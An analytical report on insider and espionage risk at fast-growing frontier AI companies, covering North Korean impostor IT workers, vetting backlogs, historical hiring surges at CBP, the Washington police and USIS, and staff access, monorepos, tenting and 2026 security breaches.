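In May 2022 the US State Department, Treasury and FBI warned that thousands of skilled North Korean IT workers were posing as people from other countries to win remote jobs. Their wages helped pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. Such a worker may do the job competently and have no interest in the employer's secrets, but still has an employee's access. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some had copied employers' code and threatened to release it unless the company paid.

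In the scheme that official warnings describe, the worker applies with an American's identity, stolen or borrowed, and may use a stand-in or face-altering software in the video interview. A helper in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so that the worker can control it from abroad while appearing to connect from an American address. Prosecutors call a house full of such computers a laptop farm.

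In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for running a scheme from Arizona that helped North Korean workers obtain jobs at 309 US companies, including a Silicon Valley technology company and an aerospace manufacturer. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million. In a separate case in June 2025, prosecutors alleged that a worker abroad had opened export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

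KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, hired one of these workers as a software engineer for its AI team in 2024. By its own account, it held four video interviews, compared the applicant with the photograph on the application and ran a background check, which found no problems because the applicant was using a real American's identity. The company's security software raised an alarm when the new laptop began loading malware. KnowBe4 had followed its hiring procedure, and a more thorough search of the same records would only have turned up more information about the American.

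A company can defeat most of these schemes by checking that the recruit is the person in the records. The FBI advises employers to do as much of the hiring and onboarding as they can in person. Someone at the office can compare the recruit's face with an original identity document and with recordings of the interviews before handing over the laptop. If a recruit has to work remotely, the employer can repeat the identity check after the start date and question a late change of delivery address or bank account. It can also call former employers on numbers it found itself and compare applications, since the same contact details or blocks of text sometimes appear under several names.

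Meeting a candidate in person takes perhaps a few hours and a flight, so fast growth is a poor reason to skip it. Frontier AI companies also do much of their work in offices. In 2025 Anthropic's job advertisements asked staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in one, which should make it difficult for someone hired using another person's face to keep a job there. But contractors and staff in distant countries may never visit an office, and a meeting will not expose an agent who applies under their real name.

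AI has made the deception easier. Before, a false applicant for an engineering job had to be a competent engineer or have one nearby to help. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model, Claude, to prepare for interviews and to do the technical work after they were hired.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has also been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that, according to Anthropic, such people could be after its proprietary information, and outsiders could also pressure existing employees.

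This disclosure deserves more weight than the prospectus's warning about growth and culture, because it concerns something the company says has already happened. But neither Constantin nor CBS News reports how many such applicants there were, who sent them or whether any got a job.

### What the companies disclose about their vetting

According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously, but did not describe its checks. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann called the company one of the world's most targeted organisations and said it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states.

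No frontier AI company appears to have published how deeply it checks recruits, how many applicants fail or how many people do the checking. A detailed description of the checks would help a spy prepare, but the failure rate or the number of vetting staff would reveal very little. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether vetting has kept up with hiring.

*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counter-intelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. 虎嗅网 gives 22 for OpenAI in 2026, up from nine the year before, and credits Revelio Labs, whose estimates of the two companies' headcounts have been unreliable. Anthropic's 33 were roughly one for every hundred people it added over a similar period. The hiring shows that the companies are spending more on the threat. But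 the advertised jobs mostly involve tracking hostile groups and investigating incidents, so the figures are little help in establishing who reads the background checks of several thousand recruits.

### When hires outpace reviews

The number of people a company needs for vetting depends mainly on the hours it spends on each recruit. No company has published those hours, so the illustration below uses two invented values. It applies them to the 3,500 people OpenAI would add under its reported plan and assumes that each vetter works 1,800 hours a year.

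| Staff time per recruit | Total hours | Person-years | Reviewers needed to finish in 285 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7,000 | 4 | 5 |
| 40 hours | 140,000 | 78 | 100 |

Two hours is enough to order a commercial check, read the result and ask about a discrepancy. Forty hours would allow long interviews with the applicant and several people who know them, a search for outside businesses and affiliations, and a written assessment. The last column is higher than the person-years because the plan runs only from March to December. The real load would be higher still, because the table leaves out applicants who fail or withdraw and replacements for staff who leave.

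A company of OpenAI's size could afford a hundred reviewers, but it might not find that many. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, says in The Straits Times' *Help wanted* that "demand outstrips the supply" of experienced people from government.

Software may reduce the hours a background check takes. A DCSA official said the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and pass the result to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). This should help most with collecting and comparing records, and is less likely to shorten a conversation with a former colleague who is deciding how frank to be.

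A company with too few reviewers builds up a backlog. If it hires *h* people a week and can review only *r*, the backlog after *t* weeks is (*h* − *r*)*t*, and the last person in the queue waits (*h* − *r*)*t* / *r* weeks. OpenAI's plan works out at about 86 hires a week. If the company had some 70 reviewers, enough for 60 of the forty-hour reviews a week, the backlog would grow by about 26 people a week.

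| Weeks since hiring began | Recruits waiting | Wait for the last in line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | 4 weeks |
| 20 | 520 | 9 weeks |
| 40 | 1,040 | 17 weeks |

The reviewers in this example can handle only 70 percent of the recruits, so by the end of the plan a new recruit would wait four months, and the queue would keep growing until hiring slowed.

The company could let nobody start until the review is complete. After 40 weeks it would have 1,040 fewer new employees than it planned. It would also lose candidates, since a good researcher with several offers is unlikely to wait four months for one of them.

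The company could instead make each check shallower. Cutting each review from 40 hours to 28 would eliminate the backlog in this example. This is probably the most tempting choice for a company in a hurry, because every recruit is still checked and outsiders can't see that the check is shorter. A more careful version would cut hours only for recruits who could do little damage. If 500 of the 3,500 recruits received the 40-hour review and the rest received two hours each, the work would take 14 person-years instead of 78.

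The remaining choice is provisional access, in which recruits start work after a quick check and get limited permissions until the full review is done. After 40 weeks in the example, 1,040 people (about 13 percent of the company's staff) would be working without a completed review.

The US government lets about 80 percent of the people it vets start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council, although only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter. Before someone starts, officials review their forms, their fingerprints and the few record checks most likely to reveal a problem. In April to June 2026, this review took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 days for moderate-risk ones.

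Provisional access protects a company only if the permissions are actually limited and someone withdraws them when a review goes badly. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that, according to a government audit, the Transportation Security Administration failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 US airports. Some workers received badges before their checks were complete, and some kept active badges for months after notices that should have disqualified them.

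## What fast hiring did to vetting in government agencies

AI companies publish too little about their vetting to show whether fast hiring has weakened it. But auditors, prosecutors and journalists have investigated some government bodies that hired or vetted people in a hurry. The US Border Patrol doubled in less than two and a half years. The police in Washington, D.C., hired at least 1,500 officers in two years. USIS, a company that investigated job applicants for the federal government, allegedly skipped its own quality reviews to meet its targets.

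### The Border Patrol, 2006 to 2009

The Border Patrol, the part of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) that guards the land between official crossings, grew from roughly 10,000 agents in August 2006 to just over 20,000 in December 2008 to meet a government mandate. GAO's *Border Security* (2012), an audit of CBP's defences against corruption, includes a letter in which CBP's parent department acknowledged that the offices that vet staff had received no extra resources for this growth. The department had a reason to emphasise the strain on those offices, because it was arguing that new vetting duties would need new money, but the audit found plenty of evidence of that strain.

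CBP kept investigating applicants but postponed checks on people it already employed. Its policy was to reinvestigate every officer and agent every five years. Officials told GAO that they did few reinvestigations from 2006 to 2010 because they were busy meeting hiring targets. By 2010, 15,197 reinvestigations were overdue, a number equal to more than a third of CBP's officers and agents. Because a reinvestigation comes due only after five years, nearly all the employees with overdue checks must have joined before the hiring surge.

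Quality control also suffered. Under a programme set up in 2008, vetting staff were supposed to review a sample of completed investigations every month. They did this inconsistently and could not tell the auditors how many they had reviewed, because they had not kept the review checklists. They had records of only 16 separate reviews over three years, and said these had found no significant deficiencies.

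Congress then ordered CBP to start all the overdue reinvestigations by July 2011. By September 2012 CBP had completed 15,027, cleared 13,968 employees and referred three other cases for possible discipline. In about 62 percent of the cleared files, investigators had found some issue, such as dishonesty or drug use, that vetting staff decided did not warrant discipline. The three referrals suggest that the delay had hidden few serious problems. But the vetting staff made these decisions while working through a backlog, and without regular quality reviews nobody could tell whether they had been too lenient.

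Most surge recruits also joined without a polygraph (lie-detector) test, which CBP introduced for some applicants in 2008 and for all of them in October 2012. Applicants failed 46 percent of the 11,149 tests in that period. One admitted that his brother-in-law, a known drug smuggler, had asked him to use the job to help move cocaine. The failure rate is not a reliable estimate of how many earlier recruits were unfit, because the failures include people who missed their appointment, and a polygraph records bodily reactions that an honest but nervous person can also have.

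GAO measured harm mainly by counting employees arrested or indicted for corruption, such as taking bribes or smuggling drugs. The table compares these counts with the size of the workforce.

| Fiscal year | Officers and agents hired for the southwest border | CBP employees | Corruption arrests or indictments | Per 10,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | not given | 42,409 | 27 | 6.4 |
| 2006 | 2,341 | 43,545 | 14 | 3.2 |
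| 2007 | 4,746 | 47,606 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 2008 | 5,036 | 52,543 | 21 | 4.0 |
| 2009 | 5,171 | 58,600 | 29 | 4.9 |
| 2010 | 1,100 | 58,724 | 18 | 3.1 |
| 2011 | 2,012 | 59,820 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 2012 | not given | 60,591 | 12 | 2.0 |

Measured from 2007, the rate almost tripled during the surge, but its highest point since 2005 came before the surge. Allegations of all kinds, from drug smuggling to a lost badge, stayed between 12 and 14 per 100 officers and agents from 2006 to 2011. These figures give little support to the idea that the surge made the average employee more corrupt.

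GAO counted arrests by the year of the arrest, not the year the employee joined, so its figures cannot show whether surge recruits did worse than their colleagues. Corruption can also take years to discover. In 2007, CBP arrested an officer in El Paso for a marijuana conspiracy that had begun in 2003. The agency suspected that she had taken the job in order to smuggle, but she was hired well before the surge.

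Closer scrutiny could explain part of the peak in 2009, when CBP set up an office to look for suspicious patterns in border-crossing data and created special integrity officers. Employees on the southwest border, where most of the recruits went, accounted for 65 percent of the corruption arrests and more than their share of allegations. A senior official suggested that inexperience might help explain the high share of allegations, but exposure to bribery matters too, and drug traffickers were trying hardest to bribe employees on that border.

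The Border Patrol found that 75 percent of its former employees arrested for alleged corruption had worked near their old homes, where friends and relatives could pressure them. It stopped giving trainees a first posting within 100 miles of home. The 75 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of honest agents also worked near home, though the rule sounds sensible.

### The Washington police, 1989 and 1990

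In 1988 Washington had to enlarge its police force to nearly 4,000 officers to receive a large federal payment. The Christian Science Monitor's *As Cities Move to Expand Police, Experts Raise Flags*, published in December 1993, counts 2,125 recruits over the next two years. Human Rights Watch's *Shielded from Justice* gives 1,500, perhaps because it excludes replacements for officers who left.

The department postponed background checks, and some recruits started street duty without any. Many later turned out to have criminal backgrounds, according to Human Rights Watch. This is the most direct evidence in these cases that skipping vetting let in people whom a check would have caught, because ordinary background checks are best at finding criminal records.

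The police academy had also become less demanding. GAO's *D.C. Government* (1990) found that the academy cut recruit training from 817 hours to 593 between July 1987 and March 1988. The academy's former director said the police chief wanted officers on the street as quickly as possible to deal with crime emergencies. In 1988, 39 percent of recruits failed the final examination on their first attempt, and that October the academy stopped giving it. The chief also overruled recommendations to dismiss five recruits for failing their courses, though all five then passed retests.

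These changes came just before the large classes of 1989 and 1990, so the hiring drive was not their only cause. Some of the missing hours had been field trips, and by early 1990 the course was back up to 653 hours. The Monitor reports that the department lowered required test scores during the drive, but GAO found that the pass mark on the entry test had already dropped from 60 to 50 out of 100 in 1983. The academy's records were too poor to establish much more, and the auditors could find only seven syllabuses for 46 recruit classes.

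The 1989 and 1990 classes accounted for half of the 200 officers arrested over the following three years, on charges from shoplifting to murder. Human Rights Watch notes that nearly a quarter of the roughly 100 recruits charged were accused of crimes involving domestic violence. The Washington Times (2005) reports that more than two dozen recruits went to prison, and that officials blamed poor background checks by an overstretched system.

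The recruits' half of the arrests is a high share only if they made up much less than half of the force. If they were a fraction *s* of all officers, their arrest rate was (1 − *s*) / *s* times that of their colleagues. A summary of a 1994 Washington Post series, published by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, puts them at a third of the officers on the street, which would make their arrest rate twice as high. With 1,500 recruits in a force of 4,000, it would be 1.7 times as high. But if there were 2,125 recruits and all of them stayed, they would have been 53 percent of the force, with a slightly lower arrest rate than their colleagues. Some must have left, so a higher rate is likely, though less certain than the figure of half alone suggests.

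In December 1993 police arrested twelve officers on drug charges, ten of whom had been hired in the surge. That proportion is well above any estimate of the recruits' share of the force, but people arrested in one conspiracy case may well know each other, and many of these officers worked in the districts they came from. The recruits were also probably younger than their colleagues, and young people are arrested more often.

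Arrests may also have been rising for other reasons. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reports that more than 100 Washington officers were arrested during the five years that one official, Samarra, spent in internal security. If those years came before the surge, arrests had risen from about 20 a year to 67. But about 33 of those 67 arrests were of officers from outside the surge classes, so arrests of other officers would have risen too, perhaps because the drug trade had grown or investigators were looking harder.

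Washington had hired police quickly before. Jerry Wilson, who became police chief in 1969, told The Christian Science Monitor that the force took on 2,000 officers in his first year and a half without serious problems. He was judging his own record, and he conceded that the later drug trade made the comparison unfair. Still, his account suggests fast hiring does not always lead to scandal. Human Rights Watch also cites reports of incomplete checks on recruits outside the surge, in late 1996 and early 1997.

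### USIS and the clearance backlog

From 1996 to 2014, USIS conducted background investigations for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency. Its investigators interviewed people, searched records and wrote reports. A reviewer was supposed to read each report and send it back if anything was missing. Once USIS marked a case complete, OPM paid most of the fee, which ranged from $95 to $2,500.

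The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014) accuses USIS of releasing at least 665,000 investigations, about 40 percent of its total, between March 2008 and September 2012 without reviewing every report in them. Staff called the practice "dumping". At the end of the day, an employee would use software to mark unread reports as reviewed, starting with the simplest. The employee who did most of the dumping wrote in a 2010 email that the only ways to speed up review were to "(a) hire or (b) dump".

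OPM came close to discovering this in April 2011, when it noticed that USIS had marked many reports as reviewed although nobody there had opened them. USIS blamed software problems. The Justice Department alleged that the company also stopped dumping while auditors were on site, and that its records of deficient work omitted some of the cases OPM had sent back. The government's case, which grew out of a lawsuit by former USIS director Blake Percival, never went to trial. According to the Justice Department, USIS and its parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them, in exchange for a release from liability.

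The complaint measures harm by the number of unreviewed files and the money paid for them, and does not count the people who were wrongly given clearances. In all six of its examples, OPM later reviewed the investigation. Government Executive's *Top Contractor for Background Checks Charged With Fraud* (2014) notes that USIS had checked Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency secrets, and Aaron Alexis, the Navy Yard shooter, but the complaint does not link either man to a skipped review.

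USIS cut corners, and it had an incentive to do so even without a hiring surge. It was paid for each case it delivered, and OPM also gave it $11.7 million in bonuses for 2008 to 2010, partly for finishing on time. A frontier AI company could create a similar incentive, without fraud or a government contract, by judging its vetting team on how soon recruits can start work.

The government stopped using USIS in September 2014. Judging by the complaint's figures, the company had been completing about 30,000 investigations a month, so OPM lost a great deal of capacity at once. The queue of unfinished investigations grew to several hundred thousand and peaked around 2018. In this case the result was delay, with agencies waiting longer for people they wanted to employ. The loss of a large supplier probably contributed more to the delay than any increase in hiring.

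The government then cut the backlog by adding investigators, allowing more interviews by phone and video, and replacing some periodic reinvestigations with automated record checks. The last two changes reduced the work done on each person, which may have removed effort that was rarely useful or made the checks less thorough. The size of the backlog does not indicate which.

### How far the cases apply to AI companies

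The AI companies have grown faster than CBP did. At the height of CBP's hiring surge, people hired that year made up about 26 percent of officers and agents on the southwest border, whereas about two-thirds of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined within the previous year. CBP had to vet more people, but it also had many more experienced staff per recruit. If the share of newcomers matters, CBP's record may understate the strain on an AI company.

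Researchers are scarce, which makes them easier to assess in some ways. A company can read a candidate's papers and talk to former colleagues, while Washington had to find a fixed number of police officers within two years. An invented researcher would also be hard to pass off in a small field. But a company can learn little about a person's loyalties from a strong publication record, and most of the new staff at AI companies are not researchers.

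CBP officials said that some employees had run into money trouble after joining and become vulnerable to bribes. High pay should make ordinary bribes less tempting to AI engineers, but a training method may be worth far more to a buyer than one unsearched truck is to a smuggler, so the bribes could be larger. A high salary also does not protect someone whose relatives are under threat.

An AI company can also act faster once it suspects someone. It can close an employee's accounts in minutes, whereas CBP needed another agency's approval, and perhaps negotiations with unions, before it could even give current officers a polygraph test. Speed helps less if the insider has already taken information. A corrupt border officer has to be at work for each shipment, so suspending the officer stops the smuggling, but an engineer who has copied or memorised a method can still pass it on after losing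 access.

The companies' greatest disadvantage is that their checks are shallow to begin with. CBP's investigations covered up to ten years of an applicant's life and used fingerprints, financial disclosures and law-enforcement records, so even an investigation without a quality review went much deeper than a commercial check. A private employer that trims its checks is left with less information about its applicants.

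Harm is also harder to count at an AI company than at a border agency or police department. When border agents or police officers commit crimes, other investigators can discover them, often because drugs turn up or a victim complains. But nothing goes missing when someone copies a training method, so a company could have few known cases because its staff are honest or because it has failed to notice the thefts.

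CBP could not tell GAO which of its screening tools had led it to reject applicants, because its database did not record this. An AI company could avoid this gap by recording when each employee joined, how thoroughly it vetted them and whether they were later involved in a security incident. It could then compare employees it hired in its busiest months of recruitment with everyone else. GAO's figures for the Border Patrol do not allow that comparison.

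## Onboarding and what new staff can reach

Vetting helps a company decide whom to hire, but what a dishonest recruit could steal depends on the accounts and permissions that come with the job. Companies typically grant most of these within days, before anyone has seen much of the recruit's work.

### From signing to full access

A recruit usually signs a confidentiality agreement along with the contract, which gives the company grounds to sue over a leak but cannot prevent one. The IT department then creates an account in the staff directory, and a single login typically opens email, chat, documents and code. The company can therefore revoke all of a person's access at once, but anyone who steals the login can open whatever its owner could.

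New recruits receive a door badge and a laptop that the company can update or erase remotely. Many companies also issue a small hardware key that staff must use to log in, so a stolen password is useless on its own. Security training usually follows in the first days or weeks, sometimes after recruits can already use their accounts.

Once a login has confirmed who someone is, permissions determine what they can open. Large companies usually attach permissions to groups, such as all staff, all engineers or one research team, rather than to individuals. A recruit's default access is everything they get by belonging to these groups. For anything more, they have to ask, and a manager or the system's owner decides.

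OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes AccessManager, an internal tool for access requests that used GPT-4 to suggest a role giving the employee the access they needed and little more. OpenAI wanted to rely less on "broad, generic, and over-permissive roles". A person checked each suggestion, and some roles required approval from several people. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that the tool granted access for a limited time, which helps prevent privilege creep because nobody has to remember to withdraw old permissions. The tool covered research infrastructure, and it is unclear from OpenAI's description how many permissions across the company worked this way.

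### What a vetting mistake costs

Suppose a company hires *n* people, each with a chance *q* of being a thief whom the vetting missed. If default access lets each hire reach a fraction *f* of the company's secrets, which are worth *V* in total, the company can expect to lose at most *nqfV* to these thieves. Halving either *f* or *q* halves this maximum.

If a company has 100 equally valuable projects and every recruit can read all of them, a thief who passes the background check can take all 100. If each recruit needs to see only three, need-to-know access would limit the thief to those three. To get the same benefit from vetting alone, the company would have to catch 97 of every 100 thieves who now get through, which no commercial background check could do.

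The example makes need-to-know access look more effective than it is, because a real thief would try to join the team with the best secrets and could learn more by asking colleagues. But narrow permissions also limit the damage from employees who later turn against the company, careless employees, and outsiders who steal an honest employee's login. Better vetting before hiring would prevent few of these cases.

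Broad default access is still tempting when a company hires quickly. If each of the 3,500 people OpenAI reportedly planned to add in 2026 needed ten permissions beyond the basic ones, managers would have to decide 35,000 requests. At ten minutes each, that would take about 5,800 hours, or a little over three person-years. If each request also held up a recruit's work for two hours, the company would lose 70,000 hours, or 39 person-years. The ten permissions, ten minutes and two hours are invented, but they suggest that most of the time lost to narrow defaults comes from waiting, which a company can reduce by answering requests quickly.

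Rapid growth makes access decisions harder. Whoever approves a request has to know what the permission gives access to and whether the job requires it. At a company where two-thirds of the staff joined within the past year, that person may be new too. The easy solution is to approve everything, or to copy the permissions of an existing team member, who may still have some from an earlier role.

Too little access is also easier to notice than too much, because an engineer who cannot open a file complains the same day, while nobody complains about having extra access. Managers who respond to complaints will keep widening access, and they may learn that they gave too much only after a theft, if they discover the theft at all.

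### OpenAI's shared code and chat

The best first-hand account of working at OpenAI during its growth is *Reflections on OpenAI*, a July 2025 essay by the engineer Calvin French-Owen, published on calv.info. When he joined in May 2024, the company had a little over 1,000 people. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he had been there longer than about 70 percent of them. These round numbers fit the formula for the newcomer share if about 10 percent of the original staff had left.

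French-Owen writes that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including reporting lines and hiring processes. Almost all communication at OpenAI ran through Slack, a workplace chat service, and he received perhaps ten emails during his time there. Engineers worked in a giant monorepo, a single repository that holds most of a company's code. He does not describe how OpenAI vetted him or set up his accounts.

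At OpenAI, small groups began projects without asking permission, and engineers moved between teams with little notice. When the team building Codex, the company's coding agent, needed help to meet its launch date, two experienced ChatGPT engineers joined it the next day. Such a move is easier if the engineers can already read the new team's code and don't have to apply for access.

He also calls OpenAI very secretive. He could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. Slack was divided into several workspaces with different permissions, and the company guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. French-Owen admired the company and found it hard to leave, so he had little reason to exaggerate its disorder.

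Reuters gave a more critical account in November 2026, in a story that NDTV republished. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone who could access its code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. They attributed this to the monorepo. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, and some employees worried that a determined thief could find crucial information there.

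A monorepo has this effect because GitHub grants read access to a whole repository and cannot hide one folder from someone who can read the rest (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). A company can require a folder's owners to approve changes to it, which may stop a newcomer from inserting harmful code but does not stop them from copying its contents.

Companies accept this because a monorepo makes it easy to reuse code and change several projects together. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that the problem is the concentration of risk when one identity has broad access, not monorepos themselves. He suggests that pieces of code that need different levels of trust may not belong in the same repository.

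OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not hold all its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI may have restricted access to its most valuable projects and left many other valuable ones open. The absence of weights is reassuring, but it is still unclear how much a thief could learn about training methods. Reuters does not report how many employees could read the monorepo or whether new engineers got access on their first day.

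The monorepo's complexity once offered some protection against theft, because a thief might have needed months to work out which parts mattered. French-Owen saw half a dozen libraries for tasks such as managing queues, and he found carefully engineered code by Google veterans alongside throwaway notebooks by people just out of a doctorate. AI agents can now search that much material quickly, and French-Owen thought Codex was really good at navigating a large codebase. An agent that helps new recruits become useful in their first week would be just as helpful to a dishonest one. It could also search other internal documents. According to a court filing, the engineer accused of planting a recording device at OpenAI had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel.

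### Tents, fingerprints and closed buildings

By July 2025 OpenAI had moved some of its work to need-to-know access. The Financial Times described the changes, citing unnamed people close to the company, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises them. Under a system called tenting, the company "reads in" a project's members, and only they can see its code and data or discuss it. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that this rule applied even to senior staff. OpenAI had used tenting for o1, the reasoning model it developed in 2024.

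OpenAI added fingerprint scans at sensitive labs, so a borrowed badge is not enough to get in. It disconnected some systems from outside networks. On others, it blocked unapproved internet connections, which makes it harder to send files out. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds that the company limited where staff could discuss sensitive work.

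The changes reportedly sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. This requires only access to the finished product, so tents would not have prevented it. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach.

Reuters's sources described broad access to code more than a year after the report on tents. Perhaps the sources were describing earlier years, or perhaps the tents covered only selected projects while most other work stayed in the monorepo. French-Owen, who left shortly before that report, saw both a shared monorepo and a strong habit of secrecy.

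Constantin cites a November 2026 Financial Times report of further physical barriers. OpenAI had turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and it kept private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta housed its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees could not enter, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit.

Physical barriers protect conversations and whiteboards, which file permissions do not cover. They may be especially useful during fast growth. In an office of 100 people, someone will probably notice a stranger at the next desk, but an unfamiliar face does not stand out when hundreds of colleagues arrived last month. The company then needs a turnstile to keep strangers out.

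These restrictions hinder research. One person told the Financial Times that with the early tents "you either had everything or nothing", though over time OpenAI gave more people access to the specific things they needed. City AM reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Finer divisions should reduce the frustration, but someone must decide who belongs in each one, and there are more of these decisions to make as the company hires.

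A lab of 200 researchers contains 19,900 pairs who might exchange ideas. If the lab splits the researchers into ten tents of 20, only 1,900 of those pairs can still discuss their work in full. Most of the other 18,000 pairs would never have exchanged useful ideas, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones would have.

French-Owen writes that the best research managers connect many separate efforts and combine them to train a bigger model. A company could preserve this by reading a few such managers into many tents, though they would then be the most attractive people to bribe or threaten. Tents would also make it harder to notice when two teams are solving the same problem. Even without tents, three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating at OpenAI before it chose one to launch.

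There are no figures on how much tenting has slowed research. OpenAI said in August 2026 that stricter standards for its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but those standards mainly restrict AI agents, not staff. Tenting may also make recruitment harder. Reuters notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture partly to attract employees, many of whom come from universities, where people discuss their work freely.

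### What outsiders reached in 2026

Broad access also makes an honest employee's account more valuable to steal. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude models to find weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, then used those weaknesses to take over ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub, which gave the researchers a way into the monorepo. According to Plumb, they reached it in less than 72 hours, proposed one harmless change to prove they had access, and stopped without reading the code.

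OpenAI fixed the flaw on its side about 14 hours after Hacktron first reported it. A spokesperson said the company had thanked the researchers and taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that the researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI and received a $6,500 reward.

The researchers believed they could also have reached Slack and email, but they did not test this. The access they did gain is enough to show why default access matters even when staff are honest. The employee had done nothing disloyal, so deeper vetting would have made no difference.

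The risk also depends on how many accounts have access. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of taking over any particular account. If 3,000 accounts can read a repository, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of getting in through at least one of them that year. If only 50 can read it, the chance is about 5 percent. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that each account is compromised independently, whereas at OpenAI a single set of flaws exposed several employees at once. Even then, an attacker needs one of the exposed accounts to have access to the right repository.

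In October 2026 another security company, Cathedral, said it had broken into Anthropic. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed, then its AI agents got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software from outside suppliers. The agents reportedly reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including some about Anthropic's most advanced models.

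Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the intruders did not reach its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum.

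Both companies have an interest in how the story is told. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Cathedral sells cybersecurity to companies and the US government. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He said that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. He added that connections to outside software are a huge problem for any company.

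The Anthropic case is weaker evidence about staff permissions than the OpenAI one, because the reports describe flaws in suppliers' software rather than a stolen employee account. But it shows that research information spreads into ordinary office systems. A company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers while its staff explain their methods in meetings that software transcribes. The outsider who broke into OpenAI in 2023 likewise reached Slack channels open to the whole company.

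Infobae argues that each AI lab is in effect two companies, one that builds the model under tight security and one that handles pay, sales and meetings with the same tools as any ordinary business. This division explains much about where intruders got in. Infobae also claims that the tighter security around the model stopped the intrusions, but nobody knows whether it would have done so at OpenAI, because Hacktron stopped voluntarily.

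OpenAI announced in early November that Cathedral's researchers would help test its defences, and raised its top reward for exceptional findings to $172,000, including bonuses, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses its own models to search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections. At a growing company, such a search is useful only if staff repeat it often, because every week of hiring adds new accounts.

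Coding agents now often work under an employee's login, so they can read whatever the employee can and may keep doing so while the employee is asleep. Avakian advises companies to give agents separate identities where possible, with only the permissions they need and passwords that expire quickly. He would start by listing which login each agent uses and what that login can access.

### Teaching staff about strangers

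Staff can also give secrets away without anyone accessing their accounts. OpenAI's training warns employees that outsiders may offer them money, listen in cafés or try to seduce them, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. One story in the training is about a foreign spy service that sent a woman with champagne to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then another woman and finally a young man. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

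OpenAI also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after meetings. It says the whiteboard rule is needed because a spy service could have compromised kitchen or cleaning staff. These workers can enter many rooms as part of their job, so they have broad physical access by default, even without a password. OpenAI repeats the reminders often, including on Slack.

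French-Owen noticed that OpenAI gave few branded items even to new employees, unlike companies that hand them out at careers fairs. He does not say that this was for security. When OpenAI did sell some, staff rushed to order them.

Wiping whiteboards protects information even if staff forget the lecture about spies. Not wearing a company logo probably helps less. It makes an employee harder to spot in a café, but a spy service's recruiter can read the same public professional profiles that workforce-data companies can use to count AI staff. Advice about friendly strangers is the hardest to follow, because nearly all of them are harmless, and an employee who has just moved to San Francisco for the job may be keen to make friends.

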